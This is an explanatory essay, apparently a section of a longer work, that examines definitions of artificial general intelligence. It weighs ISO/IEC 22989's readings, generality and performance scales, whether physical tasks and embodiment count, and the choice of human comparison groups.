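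The historical argument is limited because the people who popularized the term didn't all mean "everything." Voss wanted a system that could learn anything, and Goertzel thought total generality impossible. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also appeal to the original meaning, which they describe as flexible competence across "a wide range of environments and tasks," including unfamiliar ones. This definition adds adaptability to the broad reading but doesn't require every human task.

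A better argument is that "broad" has no clear boundary. Suppose a system does a thousand varied tasks well, and its makers remove its abilities one at a time. No single removal turns a broad range into a narrow one, yet eventually the system can only play chess. Many useful words, such as "tall," are vague in the same way, but the vagueness matters more when a large payment depends on whether the word applies.

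Requiring a system to perform every human task sets a definite threshold, but nobody can tell when a system has reached it. There is no complete list of human tasks, and people keep inventing new ones, so no finite number of successes can prove that a system qualifies. This definition is therefore good for rejecting claims of general intelligence but nearly useless for confirming them. Requiring only a broad range of tasks makes such claims hard to reject, because a case can be made for almost any versatile system and critics have no agreed way to answer it.

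### Levels between the two

One alternative is to rate how general a system is instead of deciding whether it is general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes a scale with five levels of generality above zero and rates four systems as examples.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
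| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to close relatives of it | AlphaGo, which plays Go |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different mental abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | None |

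The broad reading corresponds roughly to G.3. Morris and colleagues' phrase "most tasks" is close to G.4, and the strong reading corresponds to G.5 without the physical tasks. The scale also sensibly places the self-driving taxi one step above a Go program and one step below a chatbot, whereas the taxi counts as both narrow and general under a literal reading of ISO/IEC 22989.

ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at level G.3, even though Claude was much more capable and could operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on their other scales, for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, which keeps range mostly separate from those qualities. But this makes G.3 very wide, covering everything from a chatbot that can do a few kinds of writing and reasoning to a system that is one domain short of handling a majority of domains.

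The scale also needs a list of domains. Like tasks, domains have no agreed divisions, so a system could reach G.4 on one list but not on another. G.5 also leaves unclear what "a human" means. Still, a claim that a system has reached G.4 is easier to debate than a claim that its range is broad, because others can ask which list of domains the claim uses.

### Are humans general?

Some researchers reject both readings because they think the word "general" is a mistake. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution specialised people in the skills that kept them alive. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to people but is hard for machines, while the reverse is true of chess. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who loses to software that is not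 especially difficult to write. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

They conclude from this that a definition based on human abilities contradicts itself by using the word "general." Dropping the human standard doesn't justify the word either, they argue, because no system can be good at everything. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning or optimisation method is best for every possible problem. They add that a system with limited energy to spread over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each.

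Hassabis had already objected when Goldfeder's co-author Yann LeCun made a similar case in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and argued that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems.

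That answer seems right about brains, but it is a weak objection to the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989, which require a broad range of tasks on one reading and the tasks a human can perform on the other, but not every computable task. The "No Free Lunch" result covers all possible problems, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn, whereas the problems people care about tend to have patterns in common. The argument about energy has the same weakness, since overlapping skills don't each need a separate supply of energy. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, though they also cite cases where the tasks interfere with one another.

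Their replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, has the same difficulty. They define it as the capacity to adapt so as to exceed humans "at any task humans can do," and also to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The first half of this definition, like the strong reading, covers all human tasks and leaves unclear which humans count. They deliberately leave the definition of "useful" to other work.

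One complaint about using humans as the boundary remains fair. Under the strong reading, the AI in the ten-task example gets no credit for multiplying thirty-digit numbers, because none of the three people can do it. Predicting the shapes of proteins, as the specialist program AlphaFold does, is a more valuable example. Such abilities could make a system far more useful without bringing it any closer to AGI in the strong sense.

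### General relative to which tasks?

Majumdar objects that nobody can call a system general without saying how often each task comes up. He treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. One of his requirements, breadth, is that the system must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of reaching a set score on a task drawn at random from the distribution, where δ is the failure rate the definition allows.

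The ten-task example shows why the distribution of tasks matters. The same AI succeeds 80% of the time if all ten tasks are equally common, but only about 44% of the time in an office where running long projects is half the work and the rest is split equally among the other nine tasks.

Majumdar proves that a system can qualify under one distribution of tasks and fail under another, but the proof uses distributions that each contain a single task. The result therefore changes with whether that task is one the system does well. One task is not a broad range, so the proof doesn't show that two sensible distributions would give different results.

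He also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make a system lose its status. The proof mixes in a proportion η of a task the system fails, and it works only if η is larger than δ, the proportion of failures the definition tolerates. If a definition tolerates 5% failures and the system currently has none, the added task must make up more than 5% of the new mixture to disqualify it. A system that already fails a proportion f of its tasks drops below the standard once η exceeds (δ − f)/(1 − f), which is just over 1% if the system fails 4%. A small change can therefore disqualify only a system that is already near the threshold, as with any pass mark.

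Another of his theorems bears on the choice between readings. For a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task, because the harshest distribution consists of that task alone. Requiring competence under every distribution therefore means requiring competence at every task. Unlike the broad reading, the strong reading avoids the problem of how to weight tasks, but it also means that failing one task is enough to disqualify a system.

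Majumdar goes too far in concluding that claims about AGI are undefined without a stated distribution, and that forecasts of its arrival are category errors. "She is a fast runner" leaves out the distance, but it is clear if she is fast at every distance people race. Majumdar's own framework permits a claim about a limited class of distributions instead of just one. For example, a definition could require success on the mix of work in each of several named occupations.

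### A pile of narrow skills

Suppose a company puts a thousand narrow programs behind a router, one for each task on a published list. The system can do every task on the list, but many people would still deny that it was general because it could not do a new task.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, makes a similar complaint about language models. He agrees they cover an extraordinary variety of tasks, but thinks making them larger produces only "broader narrow intelligence," because the models can't change their own structure and people still have to adjust them for new work. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from less reading.

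Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that companies train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material, so models with high scores may not do as well in new situations. Like Roitblat, they doubt that correct answers show how a system reached them. In one comparison they describe, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts when people withheld judgment for lack of evidence.

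If a system passes a test but still seems to lack something, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think critics should improve the test instead of dictating how to build the system. This is a good reply to objections about how a system works inside. The news example supports them, because giving a confident verdict on poor evidence is visible behaviour that a better test would penalise. Requiring a single undivided mechanism would also exclude too much. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models already send each query to specialised parts of themselves, and they describe the brain as "a system of systems."

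The thousand programs fail for a different reason. They have no way to share what they learn, so experience with some tasks doesn't help them with others. Majumdar makes transfer between tasks a condition of AGI, requiring a system that has practised on a sample of tasks to do better on new ones than the same kind of system that hasn't practised.

The ISO/IEC definition contains no such condition, so the company's collection would qualify under the broad reading if its thousand tasks were varied enough. It would not qualify under the strong reading, because learning an unfamiliar card game is a task that humans can perform, and the collection has no program for a game invented after the company wrote its list.

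## Deciding whether physical tasks count

None of the ten tasks in the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo involves lifting anything. If the list had included carrying a sofa up a flight of stairs, all three people could probably have helped, while a chatbot couldn't. Whether that should count against the chatbot depends on three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the "tasks" in a definition include physical ones. The second is whether a system needs a body or only the ability to operate one that somebody gives it. The third is whether anything could become intelligent without a body. Someone may believe that a machine without a body could be brilliant and still think that a contract promising "all human tasks" covers moving furniture.

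### What "all tasks" covers in ISO/IEC 22989

The case for including physical tasks in the strong reading goes like this:

1. AGI in the stronger sense can do all tasks that a human can perform (Note 2 to the AGI entry).
2. A task is an action required to achieve a specific goal, and the action can be physical (the entry for "task" and its first note).
3. People perform physical actions to achieve goals, such as carrying a sofa upstairs.
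4. AGI in the stronger sense can therefore carry a sofa upstairs.

This argument may be wrong to assume that "tasks" in Note 2 has the meaning the standard gives the word elsewhere. The definition of a robot gives the assumption some support. ISO/IEC define a robot as an automation system with actuators (motors and other moving parts) that performs its intended tasks "in the physical world." That entry refers to the same definition of "task," so SC 42 used the term for physical work in at least one other place.

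Alternatively, "all tasks" in Note 2 could mean all mental tasks, because the note only reports how people "often" use the term AGI, and those people never adopted the standard's vocabulary. According to *Position*, Legg and Goertzel popularised AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and SC 42 may have had speakers like them in mind. The drafting slightly supports this reading, because the main definition of AGI cross-references the entry for "task" and Note 2 doesn't. But SC 42 was inconsistent about cross-references, so this is weak evidence.

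The entry for "AI system" gives slightly more support to the reading that excludes physical tasks, because none of its examples of outputs, such as forecasts and decisions, is a physical action. But these are only examples, and a decision can be to turn a steering wheel. The standard also has a clause on automated vehicles as an application of AI.

Regardless of the entry for "task," the reading that includes physical tasks is better. In ordinary English, "all tasks that a human can perform" includes mopping a floor, and a writer who meant only mental tasks would normally say so. But the narrower reading is defensible enough that anyone who borrows the note's wording should put "cognitive" or "physical and cognitive" before "tasks."

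Including physical tasks also makes it more important to specify which humans AGI is compared with. If a task counts whenever at least one living person can do it, AGI has to be good enough at gymnastics to win an Olympic medal.

### Why most definitions leave physical tasks out

Earlier descriptions of general machines assumed that they would do physical work. Gubrud's examples included piloting an airplane, and the machine in the quotation attributed to Minsky could grease a car and "have a fight." In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Moravec's paradox to explain why common definitions later dropped physical tasks. The paradox, which dates from 1988, is that what people find easy is hard for machines and vice versa. Once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle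 objects, Mitchell says, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

*Position*, in which researchers at Google DeepMind set out levels of AGI, excludes physical tasks from its requirements for a similar reason. Physical capabilities "seem to be lagging behind" non-physical ones, and most existing definitions concern non-physical tasks. In this framework, the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI.

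It is a poor reason to exclude physical tasks from the definition of AGI that machines are bad at them. By the same reasoning, the definition would have excluded conversation if language had turned out to be harder than walking. A better reason is that intelligence, as most people use the word, has little to do with strength or dexterity. People don't consider a physicist less intelligent because she is clumsy. But this reason only applies if the term is meant to pick out intelligence. Someone who wants to know when machines could replace human labour has no reason to exclude physical work.

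*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how researchers talk about AGI, argues that whether to count physical tasks is a question of values, because the answer depends on which tasks people consider valuable: "Privileging the mental over the physical is a normative choice." It adds that physical tasks seem no harder to turn into tests than other tasks. The first point is right, although a definition can leave something out without implying that it matters less, just as a driving test leaves out cooking. The second point is less convincing, because a company can run a thousand copies of a written exam overnight, while a thousand trials in real kitchens need kitchens, robots and someone to clean up.

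Some definitions don't make clear whether they exclude physical tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work," which seems to include building houses. *Position* infers that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can define a goal without working on every part of it.

The line between cognitive and physical tasks is also blurry. In an OECD paper on measuring AI's social abilities, Fernandes, Antunes and colleagues treat full human social interaction as taking place over time between beings with bodies. A nurse calms a frightened patient with words, but also by putting a hand on the patient's shoulder and sensing when to sit down, so it is hard to say whether the task is cognitive. Mitchell's test of whether a person could do the task at a computer is more practical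 than asking whether it is cognitive. The nurse could do some of the calming by video call, and the definition would count the rest as physical.

### Having a body or being able to operate one

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He finds the term "AGI" imprecise and uses "powerful AI" instead. The AI he describes has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could also design new equipment for its own use. This definition suits the essay, which is largely about how AI could speed up biology and medicine. Research in those fields requires experiments, so an AI that can operate laboratory equipment is more useful to biologists than one that can only write instructions.

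Google DeepMind has moved in a similar direction. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list the mental faculties that they think a general system needs. They include motor control, defined as "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators," under "generation," the ability to produce outputs. Legg and Morris co-wrote both this paper and *Position*, which excluded physical tasks. The two papers are compatible if cognitive ability includes controlling a body but not having one.

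Burnell and colleagues separate the ability to carry out an action from the ability to choose it, which they class under reasoning and planning. This helps diagnose failures, since a robot that pours coffee onto the table may have chosen the wrong place to pour or missed the right one. The framework breaks sight and hearing down into many abilities but gives touch, smell and the sense of temperature only a short passage, on the grounds that their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. Yet some manual tasks, such as buttoning a shirt in the dark, depend almost entirely on touch.

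A definition that requires only the ability to operate a body has to specify which body. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) point out in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that an AI controlling a child-sized robot would have different abilities from one controlling a robot the size of a truck. Hardware quality matters too. If an AI fails to button a shirt with a robotic hand, the fault may lie with the AI, or the hand may have too few fingertip sensors for anyone to button a shirt with it.

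One way to tell whether a robot failed because of its body or its AI is to let a person control the same robot remotely. If the person can button the shirt, the hand is good enough and the problem is the AI. If the person fails too, the test shows nothing about the AI. Zipeng Fu, Tony Zhao and Chelsea Finn of Stanford did something like this in *Mobile ALOHA* (2024), although their purpose was to collect training data. People could cook and do housework by guiding their two-armed robot on wheels, so for a fair number of chores the arms are good enough and only the control is missing.

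Amodei requires only that an AI can control existing machines, which avoids arguments about what it could do with a perfect robot. But by this standard, an unchanged AI becomes more capable whenever a better robotic hand becomes available. Burnell and colleagues accept a similarly odd result when they recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools. They compare this result to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

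### Whether intelligence needs a body

Some researchers think a system could never become generally intelligent without a body, whatever tasks a definition lists. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave one of the best-known arguments in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry explains symbols with more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad argues that the learner must connect some symbols to things in the world through the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn the word "zebra" from a description, as a horse with stripes, so a modest number of symbols learned through the senses can support a large vocabulary.

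Harnad also thought the Turing test was too narrow. In that test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But people can also pick up, sort and walk around the objects they write about. In Harnad's Total Turing Test, the machine must also match people at these physical tasks, so it has to be a robot.

Harnad's dictionary argument is weaker against current models, many of which learn from images and sound as well as text, than it was against the programs of 1990, which mostly manipulated symbols that programmers had typed in. If grounding a word means being able to recognise the thing it refers to, a camera may be enough, without a body that can move. A supporter of Harnad can reply that knowing what a horse is involves more than recognising one, which may be true but is a different argument from the one about the dictionary.

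The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made that further claim in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In one of his examples, seeing something as a chair requires grasping what it is for, which depends on facts about people, such as that they get tired and that their bodies bend in certain ways. Dreyfus argued that nobody could write all this background down as rules, and the programs he was criticising needed rules. He was largely right about those programs. But language models don't need anyone to write the rules. They can discuss what makes a chair comfortable because many people have written about how chairs feel to sit in.

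Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, thought AI research should have started with perception and movement instead of reasoning. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he observed that evolution took far longer to produce creatures that move and perceive well than to get from there to language and reasoning. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple to develop once a creature can move and perceive. His robots had layers of simple behaviours connecting sensors to motors, and no detailed internal map, because "the world is its own best model." Brooks was right that perception and movement are the difficult part, as Moravec's paradox also suggests. But language models became fluent and learned to solve olympiad problems without first learning to move through the physical world, so AI doesn't have to develop in the order he proposed.

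More recent work repeats parts of these arguments. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) argues that approaches centred on the brain or on computation are of limited use in complex real-world settings because they overlook how intelligence interacts with a body and its surroundings. *A Survey* (2025), a review of how robots learn from simulators, calls robotics essential to reaching general intelligence. Tan and Jaiswal give the most detailed case. They argue that a sentence is only one interpretation of reality. "A person smiling" suggests happiness, but the person may not be happy. Similarly, every explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually depends on somebody having safely eaten bananas of that colour.

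Most people know that death cap mushrooms are poisonous without having eaten one, because they learned it from others, usually in words. Tan and Jaiswal's example of planning is better. To choose a workable route through a building, a planner has to account for low ceilings and how much weight the floors can bear. But an architect can work out both from drawings, so the planner needs knowledge of the physical world but not necessarily a body.

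Tan and Jaiswal also consider the objection that moving and grasping belong to robotics, while AGI is about learning, planning and reasoning. They reply that the same reasoning would justify excluding vision and language too, leaving only abstract reasoning, and that decades of AI research have shown how much such abstraction misses. This is a fair warning against defining AGI too narrowly, but their argument would also justify requiring a sense of smell, so it doesn't establish where to stop adding abilities.

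They also expect most careful researchers to remain unconvinced that AGI exists until an AI controls a robot in "live, uncontrolled interactions for an extended period of time," because no test of AGI is generally accepted. They reason that exam results, broad knowledge and written tests of common sense have each failed to persuade people, so success in the real world must be what matters. But a test can be more convincing than the others without being necessary. Opinion has also shifted since 2023. Four academics at San Diego, for example, have declared current language models generally intelligent.

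People with severe paralysis are a counterexample to the view that intelligence requires physical ability. In 1995 a stroke left Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, able to move little more than his left eyelid. He composed a book, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly*, by blinking to select letters as an assistant recited the alphabet. He was clearly intelligent, but he would have failed the coffee test and the Total Turing Test, and he would not have met any definition that requires tasks such as carrying a sofa.

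The usual reply is that Bauby had lived in a working body for 43 years and had learned about the world through it. This defends the claim that a mind must develop in a body, but concedes that it need not be able to do physical tasks. People such as the Irish writer Christopher Nolan complicate even the weaker claim. Cerebral palsy severely restricted his movement from birth, yet he typed with a pointer attached to his head and won a major literary prize at 22. Nolan could still see, hear and feel, and other people took him from place to place. His life suggests that sensing the world matters more to a developing mind than acting on it. But no human has grown up on text alone, so his case can't show whether a machine could do without both.

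A definition of AGI doesn't have to settle this dispute. If a body is needed to learn certain mental tasks, a system without one will fail them, and a definition that includes those tasks will exclude it without mentioning bodies. *Position* takes roughly this approach. It says that a body may be needed to acquire some knowledge of the world, and so may be critical to some paths towards AGI, but it doesn't include a body in its definition of AGI.

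### Coffee, flat-pack furniture and virtual rooms

The best-known test that requires a body is making a cup of coffee in a stranger's house. People usually credit it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but he originally predicted that no robot would ever do it. The Charcoal Design blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes him telling a Brazilian technology magazine: "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee." He listed what the robot would have to do, such as getting through the door, taking a wrong turn, finding the kitchen and working out which object was the coffee machine. The post dismisses "never" as absurd and argues that a robot wouldn't have to learn as a child does if engineers understood the task well enough to program it. Wozniak was more hopeful on another occasion, when, Assembly Magazine reports, he challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk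 into his house and brew a perfect cup.

Goertzel, Bach and ten other researchers turned the remark into a proper test in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which grew out of a 2009 workshop. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home. It has to knock or ring, explain itself, wait for an invitation, find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically, and the householder must have no connection with its makers. The robot also has to cope with knocking on the wrong door and with incomplete equipment; for example, it should realise that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

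The twelve researchers estimated that a ten-year-old could make coffee in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in various kitchens. They thought cheating would be extremely difficult because pre-programming the movements for every coffee maker and worktop would cost too much, so the only economical approach was to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. That was reasonable at the time, but it is less so now that companies train robots on large collections of recorded movements. A company could record coffee-making in thousands of homes and produce a robot that passes the test but can't do similar chores, such as making toast.

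They offered the coffee test as an equivalent of the Turing test "for embodied AGI," but didn't claim that AGI must have a body. The test was one of seven scenarios, and others involved reading schoolbooks or joining a class as a character on a screen. They knew of the argument that general intelligence can develop only in a body like a human one, but preferred to let different kinds of research continue side by side.

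The flat-pack furniture test is similar. An AI sees the parts and instructions for a piece of furniture, then controls a robot that assembles it. This tests both reading diagrams and handling parts, and it is easy to judge whether the furniture was assembled correctly. Like coffee-making, though, it is a single task. *Position* makes a similar objection to five tests proposed by Marcus, one of which is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because even a system that passed all five might not be AGI.

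Proposals for "embodied AGI" require a wide range of physical tasks instead. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) describes five levels of robot. An L3 robot handles different kinds of task, such as grasping and dancing, under some conditions, and an L4 robot reliably handles a broad range of tasks that are new to it. L5 is an "all-purpose" robot that also understands people's emotions and social lives. Even at L5, the paper describes the robot as meeting "a wide spectrum" of daily needs, which is a broad range rather than all of them.

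"Embodied" doesn't always mean physical, either. Tan and Jaiswal count engaging with a virtual environment as embodiment, though the demonstration they want involves a real robot. In *The Tong Test* (2023), Yujia Peng and colleagues want AGI to have a body, handle an unlimited variety of tasks, set tasks for itself, understand causes and share human values. But their tests take place in a simulated world, where the body is software too. A system could do well there and be unable to pick up a real cup, because simulations rarely reproduce details such as how slippery a wet cup is.

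| Definition or test | Does the system need to do physical tasks? |
|---|---|
| METR | No |
| *Position* | No, although they would make it more general |
| Burnell and colleagues | It should be able to control a body or robotic parts |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | It has no body, but must be able to control existing machines |
| ISO/IEC 22989, broad reading | No, but physical tasks add to its range |
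| ISO/IEC 22989, strong reading | Yes, on the more natural interpretation |
| The Tong test | Yes, in a simulated world |
| The coffee and flat-pack tests | Yes, one task each |
| *Toward Embodied AGI*, L5 | Yes, across daily life |

### What robots can do

Robots are still far from general-purpose. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (November 2026) describes six levels of robot autonomy, with the human's role shrinking at each.

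| Level | What the robot handles | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Single actions | Controls it continuously |
| L1 | Skills | Commands each skill |
| L2 | Fixed tasks | Supervises |
| L3 | Tasks with several steps, given in ordinary language | Steps in on request |
| L4 | Whole missions, correcting itself as it goes | Oversees the mission |
| L5 | Anything, in any surroundings | Sets goals and preferences |

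The paper describes L0 and L1 as the most mature levels and credits models that combine language with other kinds of data for the leap to L3. L5 is still an aspiration. These level numbers have different meanings on other scales. *Toward Embodied AGI* put the robots of 2025 between its own L1 and L2, mainly because its L3 requires a much wider range of tasks. *A Survey* uses another scale, from IR-L0 to IR-L4. A company's announcement of an "L3 robot" is therefore hard to interpret unless the company names the scale.

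Robots have made coffee, but under easier conditions than those in a stranger's house. In January 2024, Figure AI showed a humanoid robot operating a Keurig machine after learning from videos of people doing it. A Keurig brews from a sealed pod at the push of a button, so the robot had less to do. In 2025, researchers at the University of Edinburgh demonstrated a robotic arm that followed spoken requests, examined its surroundings and made coffee while adjusting to unexpected obstacles. This is much closer to the spirit of the test, but an arm by itself can't enter a house or find the kitchen.

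Results across many chores are more informative than a single demonstration. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, most of them long and requiring two hands and movement around the home. The winning system, by Ilia Larchenko, Gleb Zarin and Akash Karnatak, scored 26%. That score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the system fully completed a smaller share of them. Robots have probably improved in the year since, and results may differ in a real home, but a person who completed only a quarter of these tasks would not be considered competent at housework.

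Factories are easier because the same part arrives in the same place every time. Figure AI reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The task was valuable but narrow, and it required correct placement more than 99% of the time.

Robots have had partial success at assembling furniture. In 2013, a team of robots at MIT put together a small Ikea table in ten minutes, working out the order of assembly from the shapes of the parts. In 2018, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two industrial arms assemble the frame of an Ikea chair in about twenty minutes, more than half of which was spent planning the movements. The arms followed a sequence of steps that people had programmed beforehand. The flat-pack test includes reading the instructions, which neither system did, and each system worked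 on one product its makers had chosen.

### How much work a non-physical definition leaves out

The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of jobs in the United States can be done entirely from home. They used surveys of what each occupation involves and ruled out those that require, for instance, working outdoors every day or operating vehicles. The remaining 63% include at least some work that must be done in person. The jobs that can be done from home pay better than average and account for 46% of wages, so a definition of AGI limited to remote work would cover a larger share of wages than of jobs. In poorer countries, a smaller share of jobs can be done from home.

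These figures describe whole jobs, so they overstate how much work is physical. A dentist can't work from home, but an AI doesn't need hands to read X-rays or write up notes. AGI as METR defines it could take over those tasks and leave the drilling to the dentist. An employer who used the same definition to forecast which jobs will disappear would underestimate how much jobs depend on physical work, because a clinic that has automated its paperwork still needs a dentist.

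Job statistics also leave out unpaid work. Americans spend an average of about two hours a day on household activities, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' time-use survey. A system limited to what a person can do at a computer could pay the bills and plan the meals, but somebody would still have to cook, wash up and change the beds.

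## Setting the level of performance and the comparison group

Whether or not a definition includes physical tasks, it has to specify how well a system must perform the tasks it covers. ISO/IEC 22989 requires "satisfactory" performance, which is vague. A more precise definition specifies a level of performance and the group of people to compare the system with.

### The Google DeepMind levels

The best-known replacement is a scale of percentiles. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system by the share of skilled people it matches or beats. This is the Google DeepMind position paper that leaves physical tasks out of its requirements for AGI. After reviewing nine definitions and related ideas, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, they proposed six principles for a good definition:

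1. It concerns what a system can do, not how, so the system needn't think like a person or be conscious.
2. It covers both generality and performance.
3. It requires cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
4. It depends on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
5. Its tests resemble real tasks that people value, even if simpler tests are easier to automate.
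6. It describes stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

The second principle responds to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay, which left open how well a system must perform. The fourth keeps the definition independent of law and custom, so a system that can read X-rays better than radiologists still counts as having that ability if regulators ban its use.

The principles lead to a grid that separates narrow systems from general ones and rates both on six levels. The examples date from 2023.

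| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
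| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore classed the chatbots overall as "Emerging AGI."

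The names of Levels 1 to 4 all include "AGI" when the system is general. A company could therefore have announced in 2023 that its chatbot was AGI on Google DeepMind's scale by dropping the word "Emerging." Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI was closest to what most people meant by the term. They put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging and OpenAI's at Exceptional. People who disagree in this way about where AGI begins can still agree on a system's level, which is the scale's main advantage.

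"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most." Its discussion of tests says the required share is likely to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. This is a stricter standard than "most," which in ordinary English can mean 51%. The paper also leaves open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required at certain levels.

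### Revisions since 2023

Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso." *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) called it "Exceptional," and a September 2025 revision of the original paper adopted the new name. The revision kept the ratings from 2023, so it doesn't show where later systems belong.

Shah and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, used Level 4 to set the scope of their safety planning, which covers systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They left the new risks of superintelligence for later. A high level is useful for planning because researchers have to develop precautions before such a system exists, but it would be a poor threshold for raising an alarm, since a system could do a great deal of damage before reaching it.

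The meaning of a level changed in January 2026, when Morris, Altman and colleagues described it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* as a floor of general capability, with a system's stronger abilities rising above it in spikes. This was their own view, not company policy. The 2023 rule set a minimum for most tasks, so a system could still fail at the others. In one passage, the 2026 paper describes the floor as "across all skills," which would rule out such failures if meant literally.

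Burnell and colleagues then proposed a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high-school diploma. They would compare scores on ten broad mental faculties instead of on separate tasks. They think a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. This problem is greater for Level 5 of the 2023 scale, because nobody can test every living human.

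### Choosing the comparison group

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with "a well-educated adult." They want to measure abilities that educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all of them, and they call the result "human-level AI, not economy-level AI." But their sample questions cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Very few well-educated adults could answer all three, though plenty could answer one, so a test that requires all of these answers is closer to measuring the combined knowledge they meant to avoid.

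| Comparison group | Where it appears | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled people | Level 1 | Very low for specialist tasks, which unskilled people can't do |
| Adults with secondary education | Burnell and colleagues | Moderate, and the same people for every task |
| Well-educated adults | Hendrycks and colleagues | Higher for school and university subjects |
| Adults with the relevant skill | Levels 2 to 4 | Varies with how rare the skill is |
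| Experts | METR | A professional standard |
| The best people alive | Level 5; Hassabis's definition | The record in every field |

"Skilled adults" refers to a different group for each task. Suppose a proportion *s* of adults has a certain skill, and a system outperforms everyone who lacks it. If the system also outperforms a proportion *p* of those who have the skill, it outperforms 1 − *s*(1 − *p*) of all adults.

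Suppose 1% of a country's adults can translate Arabic into French and 95% can write a clear note to a neighbour. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults in both tasks is "Competent" at both, even though it translates better than 99.5% of all adults and writes notes better than only 52.5%.

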